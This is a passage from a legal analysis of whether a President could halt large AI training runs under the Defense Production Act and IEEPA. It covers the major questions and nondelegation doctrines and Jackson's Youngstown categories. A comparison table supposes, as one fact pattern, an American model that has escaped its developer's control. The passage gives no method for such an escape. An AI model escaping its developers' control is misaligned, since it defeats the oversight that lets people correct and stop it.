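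The exception fits IEEPA best, but that statute's foreign-interest requirement would remain even if the doctrine disappeared. Title I of the DPA has no such requirement, so lifting the doctrine there could make a real difference. But the exception fits Title I less well, because Title I is mostly about directing American industry. The Act does deal with foreigners in section 721, which gives the President a specific power to block foreign takeovers of American businesses. Del Terzo notes that the President must have "credible evidence" of a threat to use it. A developer could argue that section 721 shows Congress knew how to write a security power over private companies and gave this one a much narrower purpose.

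Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who don't use it at all. His count is correct, but it doesn't mean six votes for the President, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson still found the tariffs unlawful. Kavanaugh called the question open, and a trial judge hearing a challenge to Order B could reasonably treat it as open too.

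### Whether the doctrine applies to the President

The last proposed exception is based on the president's accountability to voters. If the doctrine exists to stop unelected officials from making decisions that belong to Congress, it seems out of place when the decision is made by a president elected by the whole country.

The appeals courts split over this in cases about President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors. In September 2021 Biden ordered agencies to put a clause in their contracts requiring contractors to follow federal workplace safety rules on COVID-19. Those rules required vaccination for employees who worked on a covered contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. Biden relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the President set policies for economical and efficient government purchasing.

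The Eleventh Circuit ruled against him in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*, Judge Grant reasoned in the main opinion that a President's directive is valid only if the officials who receive it have statutory authority to carry it out. She found nothing in the Act that let every agency base its purchasing on the health of contractors' workers, and she used the major questions doctrine to support that conclusion. Haws, Harutyunyan and Bhabha (2022) report that the court also refused to treat the Act's statement of purpose as a source of power. That would be a problem for a President who relied on the DPA's general aim of promoting the national defense.

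*West Virginia* didn't settle whether the doctrine covers powers that Congress gives to the President. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Eleventh Circuit Applies the Major Questions Doctrine to a Delegation* (2023), described the question as one scholars had not yet examined. The Eleventh Circuit applied the doctrine to such powers, and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits agreed. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), reasoning that a President answers to voters in a way that agencies don't. It later vacated that decision, so no judge in California would have to follow it, though a government lawyer could still cite its reasoning against a developer there.

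Even the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would fit Order B imperfectly, because the contractor mandate set terms for companies that wanted to do business with the government, while Order B would bind developers without federal contracts.

The accountability argument also does not easily explain the Supreme Court's earlier cases. Buzbee, Rosenblum and Short's *Brief of Law Scholars Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) points out that Presidents had directed some of the agency actions the Court struck down. President Obama, for instance, personally announced the power plant plan at issue in *West Virginia*. The three law professors filed the brief against the Trump administration's freeze on federal spending, and their lawyers included Jacobi and Monast, who have criticized the doctrine elsewhere, but its history is accurate. The brief also identifies a tension in the Court's decisions.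 In cases on firing officials, the Court emphasizes that agencies answer to the President, while in major questions cases it treats them as unaccountable.

*Learning Resources* makes the presidential exception very hard to defend. Trump had ordered the tariffs himself, under a statute that gives power directly to the President, and Roberts applied the doctrine anyway. Gorsuch thought elected Presidents were, if anything, more eager for power than agency officials. Kavanaugh sided with the President but still tested the tariffs under the doctrine before turning to foreign affairs. No justice proposed a general exemption for Presidents. At most, the President's involvement might help show that a decision falls within his usual responsibilities.

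### Three sets of facts

These arguments would apply differently depending on the facts behind Order B. The table compares three scenarios: a foreign spy agency has stolen one developer's model, foreign hackers are taking control of several training clusters, and an American model has escaped its developer's control with no foreign involvement. The assessments are inferences from the opinions.

| Facts behind the order | Emergency argument | Foreign affairs argument | Elected President argument |
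|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign theft | Helped a little, because the threat is foreign, but security rules might be enough | Much stronger for the developer that lost its model than for the whole industry | Helped a little by the President's access to secret intelligence |
| Foreign attack under way | Strongest, because delay could be costly | Strongest, because the President's military powers may overlap with the statute | Helped by the need for a quick decision, but still no exemption |
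| Domestic accident | Urgent, but outside IEEPA unless the threat has a substantial foreign source | Very weak, even if the model could later cause harm abroad | Weak, because the decision depends mainly on technical judgments |

An order that went no further than its facts justified would fare better than Order B in each case. If foreign hackers controlled three clusters, a President could order training on those clusters to stop until engineers had removed the hackers. A court could uphold that order as a response to a foreign attack without deciding whether the President may halt training everywhere for 180 days.

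## Whether Congress may hand over the power at all

Even if a court decides that the DPA lets the President halt training, a developer could argue that Congress had no right to give him that power, because the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress alone. Lawyers call this limit the nondelegation doctrine. The Supreme Court last struck down a statute under it in 1935, and a developer challenging Order B would probably lose on this ground. The argument could still help the developer win, because judges often read a statute narrowly to avoid deciding whether a broader reading would be constitutional.

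The doctrine applies only where a statute grants power, so it doesn't affect Order A.

### The intelligible principle

Congress can't settle every detail itself, so the Court lets it leave decisions to officials if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Chief Justice Taft used the phrase in *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), which upheld a law letting the President adjust tariffs to match the difference between production costs at home and abroad. Congress had left the President some discretion but had told him what to aim for.

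A court applying the test asks whether Congress made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the power, and whether judges and the public could tell if an official had crossed those boundaries. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. It needs to give very little to an official who decides which grain stores count as "country elevators", but more to one whose decisions affect the whole economy.

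Courts judge a delegation by the power the statute grants, not by how much of it the official has used. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court said that an agency can't save an unconstitutional grant by choosing to exercise only part of it. The 180-day limit in Order B and the 30 days in Order C therefore wouldn't help the government, because the President chose them, not Congress.

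### The two statutes that failed

Both came from the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. Several states had limited oil production to stop a collapse in prices, and the Act let the President ban interstate shipment of oil produced above those limits. President Roosevelt imposed the ban. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), the Court ruled 8–1 that Congress had given him no policy or criterion for deciding whether to do so. The Act opened with a list of general aims, but the majority found that none of them addressed when to ban the oil.

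Another part of the Act let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for almost any industry. A jury convicted the owners of a Brooklyn poultry business of breaking the code for live chickens. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Court reversed the convictions because the Act gave the President practically unlimited freedom to write rules for the country's businesses.

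*Panama Refining* is the closer precedent for a training halt. In both cases Congress has not banned the activity, and the President decides whether to allow it. A developer would argue that "promote the national defense" guides that choice no better than the 1933 Act's list of aims did.

### Broad grants that survived

The Court has upheld many vague statutes since then. The best precedent for the government is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). A wartime law let a federal administrator set maximum prices that he judged "generally fair and equitable" and that would serve the law's purposes, such as preventing inflation. Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, had sold beef above the maximum price. The Court upheld his conviction 6–3, reasoning that the law's standards were precise enough for a court to tell whether the administrator had followed them.

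*Yakus* shows that Congress can let an official control much of the economy and back his decisions with prison sentences. But Congress had itself decided that the government should control prices, and it told the administrator to consider what goods had cost in the first half of October 1941. Congress made no comparable decision about computing in the Defense Production Act.

| Case | Power Congress gave | Guidance the Court accepted |
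|---|---|---|
| *National Broadcasting v. United States* (1943) | To license radio stations | The "public interest" |
| *Yakus* (1944) | To set maximum prices in wartime | "Generally fair and equitable" prices that serve the law's purposes |
| *American Power & Light v. SEC* (1946) | To restructure electric and gas holding companies | No company may "unfairly or inequitably distribute voting power" |
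| *Whitman* (2001) | To set national air quality standards | Standards "requisite to protect the public health" |

The Court used the rest of each statute to give these phrases a narrower meaning, so "public interest" in a radio law does not mean the public's welfare in general.

These cases leave Congress a lot of room to act on AI. Mark and Scher suggest that a system of government approval for AI models could leave flexible rulemaking to agencies. Such a delegation appears to pass the current test, as long as the statute makes clear which dangers the agencies should guard against.

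### The revival that stalled

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court came close to adopting a stricter test. A 2006 law required sex offenders to register, but it let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of that duty to the roughly half a million people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, one of them, argued that Congress had let a prosecutor decide whom a criminal law covered.

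Gundy lost 5–3. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as requiring the Attorney General to register the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left him little to decide. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the intelligible principle test if a majority wanted to. Only four justices stood by the test, as The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* points out.

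Gorsuch's dissent, which Roberts and Thomas joined, proposed replacing it. He would let Congress do three things:

- make the policy decision itself and leave officials to "fill up the details"
- write a rule that takes effect only if an official finds certain facts
- give the President wide discretion over matters where he already has constitutional power, such as foreign affairs

Order B would have trouble under all three. Whether to stop the country's largest training runs is a policy decision rather than a detail. The DPA's standard is what the President thinks necessary or appropriate, which is more a judgment than a finding of fact. The third would help only if the halt were part of foreign or military policy.

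Kavanaugh took no part in *Gundy* but later said the doctrine deserved another look, and Barrett then joined the Court. By then, one could count five votes for a stricter test, and perhaps six, according to Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Summer 2026 Update* (2026), a supplement to their law school textbook.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress had handed too much power to an agency. Telephone companies must pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount but did not set the share, which the agency put at 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. An advocacy group and others argued that this was a tax, and that Congress can't delegate the power to tax without setting a rate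 or a cap.

The Court upheld the fund 6–3, with Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett joining Kagan's opinion. Kagan rejected a special rule for taxes because the Court had twice refused to adopt one and because it would endanger many other statutes, including those that fund bank regulators. The rule would also produce odd results, since a law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would pass, while a law with tight limits but no dollar cap would fail.

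Kagan then found limits in the word "sufficient". A friend who is asked to order sufficient food for five people and orders 500 boxes of pizza hasn't followed the instructions. The statute also named the people the fund should help and required the services to be essential, affordable and widely used.

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented. The challengers had not asked the Court to replace the intelligible principle test, so he applied it and concluded that the fund failed. Howe and Shemtob (2025), in *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies*, note that he ended by questioning the test itself and suggesting that history offers other guides. A passage citing *Schechter* would help a developer more than the argument about taxes. In it, Gorsuch wrote that Congress must give an agency far more detailed instructions to regulate an entire industry than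 to design a tax stamp. The majority agreed that larger powers need more guidance but didn't say how much an industry-wide power would need.

A Harvard Law Review comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) called the case "another bad year for nondelegation". Hickman and colleagues think the revival lost momentum partly because nobody has produced a workable replacement for the test, but mainly because the end of Chevron deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine already address most of the majority's concerns. Kavanaugh's 2025 concurrence supports that main explanation. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay published by the libertarian Cato Institute, is more hopeful and correctly argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down another law. However, a developer would still need two more votes than the doctrine received in 2025.

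### Thomas's core of lawmaking power

Thomas offered a different theory in *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case. In a dissent that no other justice joined, he argued that the Constitution bars Congress from delegating its "core legislative power", which he defined as the power to make rules "setting the conditions for deprivations of life, liberty, or property". He argued that Congress may delegate its other powers as freely as it likes.

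Thomas wrote that Congress can't delegate its core powers, even if it does so unambiguously. He included in that core internal taxes and the regulation of trade between states, such as limits on shipping drugs across state lines. He put tariffs outside it, along with the powers to raise armies, grant copyrights and dispose of federal land. Before independence, the British king had controlled much of foreign trade, and Thomas concluded that Americans of the founding period regarded importing as a privilege that the government could refuse or charge for.

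Gorsuch objected that Article I lists the powers of Congress without dividing them into two classes. He also pointed out that the statute in *Panama Refining* covered both interstate and foreign commerce, and the Court struck it down without drawing Thomas's distinction. Their dispute matters much more for tariffs than for a halt on domestic training, because both justices would apply the nondelegation doctrine to rules for domestic commerce.

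### Whether a training halt falls inside the core

Thomas has not written about AI training, so his view has to be inferred from his tariff dissent. A ban on domestic training probably falls inside the core. It restricts what Americans may do with their own chips in their own buildings, and anyone who willfully disobeys an order under Title I of the DPA can go to prison for up to a year. The developer keeps its chips during the halt, but that probably doesn't matter, because Thomas's definition covers rules of private conduct whose violation deprives someone of liberty or property.

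One of his own examples is Chief Justice Coke's 1611 holding that King James I could not forbid new buildings in London by proclamation, because he could not create a new offense without Parliament. A President who banned training runs would similarly be forbidding people to make something on their own property.

The government could draw some support from the same dissent by arguing that the DPA carries out the power to support armies, which Thomas would let Congress delegate. But his reason was that such powers don't involve setting the rules for taking away private rights, and an order to a private company, enforced by the threat of prison, sets such rules.

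The government's better example is a 1794 law that let President Washington stop all ships from leaving American ports, including American-owned ships, whenever he thought public safety required it. He could use this power only when Congress was not in session. Thomas cites the law as a proper delegation, although it restricted how people used their own property. The likely distinction is that the ships were engaged in foreign trade. Congress might therefore be able to let the president halt a training run that a foreign customer was paying for, but not every run in the country.

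The penalty could matter too. If a developer that ignored the halt lost only its federal contracts, Thomas might say it had lost a privilege rather than a right.

If this inference is right, the government could find Thomas's vote harder to win on a training halt than on tariffs, even though he usually reads presidential power broadly. A clearer statute wouldn't satisfy him if it still left the President to decide whether to ban training.

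### "Necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense"

Under the current test, the government would have a good case that Title I of the DPA is constitutional. The Act defines national defense and limits the President to priorities and allocations. Kagan listed statutes that a special rule for taxes would endanger, including one that lets a bank regulator charge whatever it finds "necessary or appropriate" to carry out its responsibilities. She treated that as an ordinary delegation, although the Court did not rule on it. Courts have also long given Congress more room to delegate in matters of war and defense.

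The bank fee comparison is limited, because the regulator's own budget restricts what it can reasonably charge and nothing similar restricts a halt. If "allocate" includes leaving things idle, the President could stop people from building cars or houses whenever he thought this would promote the national defense. The word "allocate" would then set no real limit, and all the guidance would have to come from the rest of the phrase.

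The more broadly the government reads the DPA to make Order B fit, the more the Act resembles the law struck down in *Panama Refining*. Even so, the six justices in the 2025 majority would probably uphold the Act, given what the Court accepted in *Yakus*.

IEEPA raises the same problem. Federal appeals courts have rejected several nondelegation challenges to it, including one in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), which concerned an engineer who had sold software to Iranian companies. The statute's limits help justify those rulings. If government lawyers persuaded a court that a small foreign shareholding satisfied the foreign-interest requirement, they would weaken one of the main reasons for thinking IEEPA constitutional.

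### Avoiding the question with a narrow reading

A court can reject Order B without striking down the DPA. Under the rule of constitutional avoidance, if a statute has two plausible readings and one raises a serious constitutional doubt, judges prefer the other. In the 2025 decision, the Supreme Court criticized the challengers for reading the telephone statute as broadly as they could to create a constitutional problem.

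The best example for a developer is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). OSHA had cut the workplace limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, from ten parts per million to one. Its statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, wording very close to the DPA's. The government argued that this let OSHA regulate a cancer-causing chemical without first showing that the existing limit left a significant risk. Four justices said that such a sweeping power might be unconstitutional under *Panama Refining* and *Schechter*, and they read the statute to require a finding of significant risk. OSHA had made no such finding, so the Court held the new limit invalid but left the statute in place. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote, and only he would have struck down the provision.

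A developer could make the same argument about Order B. It would ask the court to hold that allocating chips means directing them to some defense use, in which case the DPA would not authorize the order. The developer wants to resume training and doesn't need the Act struck down to do so. A judge would also find this reading much easier to accept than striking down Title I, which could disrupt the military's supply contracts.

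The nondelegation argument is therefore worth making even if it would fail on its own. To win outright, the developer must persuade five justices that the DPA is unconstitutional, but it can win by avoidance if it persuades them that the government's reading raises a serious constitutional doubt and that a narrower reading is plausible. Thomas suggested in the tariff case that the Court has sometimes used the major questions doctrine to avoid such doubts, and he cited *West Virginia* as an example. The developer might therefore win his vote on Order B without persuading him that the DPA is unconstitutional.

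Judges can't use avoidance to adopt a reading that the statute's words don't support. If Congress had written that the President may "prohibit the training of AI models", the court could not rely on a narrow meaning of "allocate" and would have to decide the constitutional question.

The government could also argue for a narrow reading of its own, under which the DPA allows a halt only when the President finds a serious and specific danger to military systems or critical infrastructure, much as the benzene opinion required a finding of significant risk. That reading would ease the constitutional doubt without ruling out every halt. It would save Order B only if the court also accepted that idling chips is a way of allocating them, and if the President had already made such a finding about runs above 10^26 operations.

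## The steel seizure case and Jackson's three categories

If no statute authorizes a training halt, the President would need power to order it directly under the Constitution. The leading case on such power is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which arose when President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Truman lost 6–3, but the six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which ranks presidential power by whether Congress has authorized the act, said nothing, or opposed it.

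### The strike and the seizure

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union announced that it would strike when its contracts expired on December 31. American troops had been fighting in Korea for a year and a half and needed steel for weapons and ammunition. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could only recommend terms, and the union kept working while the board considered the case. In March 1952 the board proposed a settlement, which the union accepted but the companies refused. The companies wanted a large price increase, which Truman's officials thought would wreck the government's program against inflation.

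The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before it was to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running. His order cited the Constitution, the laws of the United States and his position as commander in chief, but did not name a statute. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government.

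Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on April 21, saying that Congress could reject his action. Congress did nothing. The companies sued Sawyer, and on April 30 a trial judge ordered him to end the seizure. An appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case in mid-May and ruled against Truman on June 2, eight weeks after the seizure. The workers then struck for 53 days and won roughly the terms their union had proposed four months earlier.

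### What Congress refused in 1947

Congress had considered this problem five years before, when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes. One proposed amendment would have let the President seize an industry if a shutdown threatened public health and security. The House rejected it by more than three to one. The final Act let the government ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. If that failed, the President had to report to Congress, which could pass a law for the particular emergency.

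Truman never used the Taft-Hartley Act's 80-day delay in the steel dispute. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that Congress had passed the Act over his veto and that people saw it as anti-labor. Two other statutes let a President take over property for defense, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

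The 1947 vote made Truman's position much worse than if Congress had never thought about the subject. His lawyers couldn't plausibly say that Congress had overlooked the possibility of a strike in an essential industry, because it had considered seizure and decided to keep the decision for itself. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought this was as clear a refusal as an express ban.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, answered that declining to grant a power is different from prohibiting its use. He added that Congress had since provided a separate way to settle defense disputes, and that Truman had used it, delaying the strike for 99 days. That is a good answer to the complaint that Truman should have tried the 80-day delay first, but it doesn't show that he could seize the mills when mediation failed, because neither procedure included seizure.

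### Black, Frankfurter, Clark and Vinson

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, and his reasoning was the strictest. He held that a President's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found no power to seize the mills in either. Command of the armed forces covers fighting in a theater of war, but it doesn't let a President take private property to settle a labor dispute at home. The President's duty to see that officials carry out the laws implies that somebody else makes them. Black noted that Truman's order, like a statute, gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy and let an official write further rules. Order A would have much the same form. Even if earlier Presidents had seized businesses without authority, Black reasoned, Congress had not lost its lawmaking power as a result.

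Justice William Douglas agreed and added that only Congress can authorize a taking, because the government must pay for property it takes and only Congress can raise the money.

Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the separation of powers was more flexible than Black suggested. In his view, a long and unbroken practice that Congress knows about and never questions can show what "executive power" means. He cited *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), in which the Court let President Taft withdraw public oil land from sale. Presidents had temporarily withdrawn public land 252 times over 80 years.

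Frankfurter then looked for a similar practice of seizing factories and didn't find one. President Wilson had claimed statutory authority for his seizures. Of the 12 that Franklin Roosevelt made before Congress passed a general seizure law in June 1943, three rested on existing statutes and six came after Congress had declared war. That left three, all between June and December 1941, which Frankfurter thought far too few to establish a practice. He expressly left open whether a president could make a brief seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it.

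Justice Tom Clark, who had been Truman's Attorney General, was the most willing of the six justices in the majority to accept emergency powers. He relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but the President's instructions led to the seizure of a ship coming from one. The Court held that the instructions could not make the seizure lawful. Clark concluded that a President must follow any procedure Congress has set for the type of crisis he faces. If Congress has set none, his power "depends upon the gravity of the situation confronting the nation". Clark voted against Truman because Congress had provided procedures.

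Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought Truman had been carrying out the law. Congress had funded a huge military buildup and set up a program to control prices. A strike would have crippled the buildup, and giving the companies their price increase would have damaged the price program. Truman seized the mills to protect both until Congress could act, much as a judge might order that things stay as they are until trial. The evidence of urgency was strong. For example, the Defense Secretary had sworn that 84% of national production of certain alloy steels was going into military goods, and the companies didn't contest this.

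Vinson also gave many examples of Presidents acting before Congress did, including Lincoln's seizure of railroads and telegraph lines near Washington during the Civil War. But his argument would give a President great freedom, because almost any drastic measure helps some program that Congress has funded. Congress usually chooses the means as well as the goal.

Only Black and Douglas relied on a general rule that would have defeated Truman whatever Congress had done in 1947. Frankfurter, Jackson, Clark and Justice Harold Burton all relied heavily on Congress having already dealt with such emergencies and left out this kind of seizure. Burton also noted that the country faced no imminent invasion, and he declined to say what a President could do in that case. If Congress had never addressed the subject, Truman would have needed only two of those four votes to win.

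### Jackson's three categories

Jackson wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on whether the President acts with Congress or against it. He described three situations, which he admitted were somewhat oversimplified.

| Category | What Congress has done | What the President can rely on | What he must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorized the act, expressly or by implication | All his own powers, plus all that Congress can delegate | That Congress authorized the act; a challenger then faces a heavy burden |
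| 2 | Neither granted nor denied the authority | Only his own independent powers, some of which he may share with Congress | That the Constitution gives him a power covering the act; inaction by Congress may help him |
| 3 | Expressed or implied a will that is incompatible with the act | His own powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter | That the power is his alone, so that Congress can't control it |

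If a President loses in category 1, the federal government as a whole usually lacks the power. Jackson called category 2 a "zone of twilight" because the President and Congress may both have authority there, or it may be uncertain which of them does. He thought the outcome would probably depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on legal theory. In category 3, a court can rule for the President only by holding that Congress may not act on the subject.

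The steel seizure did not fit category 1, since the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Jackson ruled out category 2 because Congress had already covered seizures with three statutory policies, none of which Truman had followed. That left category 3, where Truman needed to show that seizing factories on strike was beyond Congress's control.

Jackson rejected each source of power the government offered. Its lawyers read the clause giving the President "the executive power" as a grant of all the executive power a government can have. Jackson asked why the Constitution would then list minor powers, such as asking department heads for written opinions. The President's command of the army didn't authorize the seizure either, because the Constitution makes Congress responsible for raising and supplying the army. The idea that a President could gain control over industry at home by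 sending troops abroad alarmed Jackson. The President's duty to carry out the laws also didn't allow Truman to go further than those laws did.

Jackson also refused to recognize a general emergency power. The framers knew about emergencies, but the only express provision they made for extraordinary powers in a crisis was to allow the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Congress could grant emergency powers in advance, and in 1939 the Attorney General had counted 99 statutes that did so. Jackson saw little need for a President to have an unwritten power as well.

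As Attorney General in 1941, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's seizure of a California aircraft plant, and Vinson quoted that defense against him. Jackson replied that the plant was under contract to the government and contained government property, and that the strikers had broken their labor agreement. He added that a judge shouldn't be bound by what he had once argued as an advocate.

### Later cases

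Jackson wrote only for himself, but the Court has since adopted his categories. Just Security's *Trump's Dictatorial Theory of Presidential Power* notes that Chief Justice Roberts relied heavily on Jackson's opinion in the ruling on President Trump's immunity from prosecution.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the settlement of the Iranian hostage crisis. An American company said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it more than $3.4 million, and had persuaded a court to reserve some Iranian assets to pay the debt. President Carter canceled such court orders and had the assets sent to Iran. The Supreme Court put these actions in Jackson's first category because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) specifically authorized them.

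No statute specifically authorized President Reagan to suspend the underlying lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted that presidents could settle claims with foreign governments. Presidents had made at least ten binding settlements since 1952, and Congress had set up a commission to distribute the money from them. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a presidential act falls "at some point along a spectrum" between authorization and prohibition by Congress, rather than neatly into one of three pigeonholes.

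In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court ruled that President George W. Bush's military commissions for prisoners at Guantanamo Bay were unlawful because their procedures violated the military justice code and the Geneva Conventions. In a key footnote, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Case of the Month Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court said that even if the President could set up commissions without Congress, he could not disregard limits that Congress had placed on him under its own war powers. *From Steel Mills to Military Commissions* notes that the majority didn't dwell on Jackson's categories, although Justice Anthony Kennedy used them in a separate opinion.

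The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Medellín v. Texas* two years later. The International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, and Bush told state courts to comply. The government argued that his instruction belonged in category 1 because treaties the Senate had approved implicitly authorized it. The Court disagreed and put it in category 3. The Senate had approved those treaties on the understanding that they would not bind American courts unless Congress passed a further law, so Bush could not make them binding by himself.

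In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court finally ruled for a President in category 3. A 2002 law let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to record it, because the United States did not then recognize any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the President can recognize foreign governments and their territory, so Congress could not make him contradict his own position. It added that the President is not generally free from Congress's control in foreign affairs.

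### Criticism and defense

The main criticism of the framework is that choosing a category often decides the case, while the evidence for the choice can be ambiguous. In *Medellín* the government also argued that Congress had accepted how earlier Presidents responded to international rulings. The Court answered that such acceptance matters only in category 2, and it had already put the case in category 3. (It also found that Congress had not accepted anything comparable.)

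Judges can read congressional silence as consent or as refusal. In the steel case, Frankfurter took Congress's failure to grant a seizure power as a refusal, while Vinson saw no prohibition and thought Truman could act until Congress objected. Vinson also described a 1941 bill to authorize seizures that some members of Congress opposed because they believed the President already had the power. The bill did not pass that session, and a judge who knew only that might have concluded that Congress wanted to deny him the power. Treating silence as consent also favors a President who acts first, because he can veto a bill that would stop him.

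The best defense of Jackson's categories is that the alternatives are worse. Black's rule would have made the suspension of claims against Iran hard to uphold, although Congress had accepted such settlements for decades. Clark's approach requires judges to decide how grave an emergency is whenever Congress has provided no procedure, and they have few good ways to do so. Under Jackson's categories, judges look to statutes, votes and committee reports, which both sides can examine.

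Rehnquist's spectrum also lets judges give different kinds of silence different weight. The House's rejection of a seizure power in 1947 was strong evidence of what Congress wanted, whereas Congress's inaction in the weeks after Truman's letters showed very little. Congress can correct a mistaken reading of its silence if it manages to pass a law forbidding what the President did. Past practice then no longer helps him, and he can continue only if the power is his alone.

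## Where a training halt falls in the three categories

Order B belongs in Jackson's first category if IEEPA or the DPA authorizes a halt. If neither does, or if the President cites no statute, as in Order A, he needs a power of his own under the Constitution. He probably has one when an AI system is already attacking the country, but probably not when experts warn that a training run may produce a dangerous model.

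### How the major questions doctrine can decide the category

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Jackson accepted that Congress can authorize an act by implication. The major questions doctrine makes it harder for an executive order to fall in the first category, because the doctrine requires clear authorization and implied authorization is seldom clear.

A judge might be 70% confident that the DPA lets the President idle chips. She would then put Order B in the first category if she adopted the reading she thought better, but not if she followed Gorsuch and required clear authorization.

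If a court finds that a statute doesn't authorize the halt, the reason should determine whether the halt falls in Youngstown's second or third category. A ruling that Congress didn't speak clearly enough points to the second, because it doesn't show that Congress opposed a halt, while a ruling that the order breaks a limit Congress wrote points to the third. An order based on IEEPA is more likely to fall in the third, because Congress deliberately left purely domestic transactions out of that statute in 1977.

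It is less certain where a halt under the DPA falls. If a court held only that "allocate" is too vague to cover a ban, the government could fairly say that Congress had been silent. A developer would reply that Congress provided a way to take over a cluster, by placing a priority contract and paying for the computing. Jackson faulted Truman for bypassing the procedures Congress provided for getting supplies. The government would answer that it doesn't want the computing. That is true, but it suggests that a halt has little to do with the Act's purpose, which the Mercatus Center describes as making critical technology available for defense needs.

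The President needs some power of his own in both the second and third categories. In *Learning Resources*, the government conceded that he had none over peacetime tariffs, so once the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute did not authorize the tariffs, it did not need to decide which of the two categories applied. Government lawyers defending Order B would probably not concede that the President lacks power of his own to issue it.

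Order C is in the first category if its statute covers the letter. If it doesn't, the agency has no other authority to rely on, and the letter fails unless the President adopts it as his own. Past practice under export control law wouldn't help him much. Del Terzo recounts that Presidents used IEEPA emergencies to keep export controls in force for 17 years after an older statute expired in 2001, until Congress passed a permanent one. Congress tolerated that practice, but it concerned exports, not work inside the United States.

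### What Congress has done about AI

Order A can't be in the first category because it cites no statute. A court would choose between the other two by looking for evidence of what Congress wants. It would find a fair amount about AI in general but very little about stopping a training run.

Most of the enacted provisions promote AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of a defense bill, lists continued US leadership in AI research and development among its purposes. It authorized nearly $5 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

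The 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department $150 million for scientific AI models, including early work on self-improving ones. The December 2025 defense act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the most advanced forms of AI and let the government restrict American investment in some AI companies in China and a few other countries.

When Congress has given the President power to prohibit something in this area, the target has usually been foreign. Examples include the new investment limits, IEEPA, the export control statute, and the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. Del Terzo presents the TikTok law as Congress's response after courts blocked Trump's attempt to use IEEPA. It passed the House 352 to 65 and the Senate 79 to 18, according to Just Security. The law's passage shows that Congress can act against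 a particular technology company when enough members think it dangerous.

Congress has also refused several times to override state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from the budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers tried again that November. Bullock wrote that December that Congress had passed none of the preemption proposals the White House had backed. A bipartisan draft from two House members would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The dispute was unresolved at the end of November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast published *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*.

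These refusals help the government a little, because a developer can't easily argue that Congress wants AI development to proceed without restraint when Congress has left the states free to restrain it. But the refusals left that power with the states and did not give it to the President.

### Silence or a choice of other means

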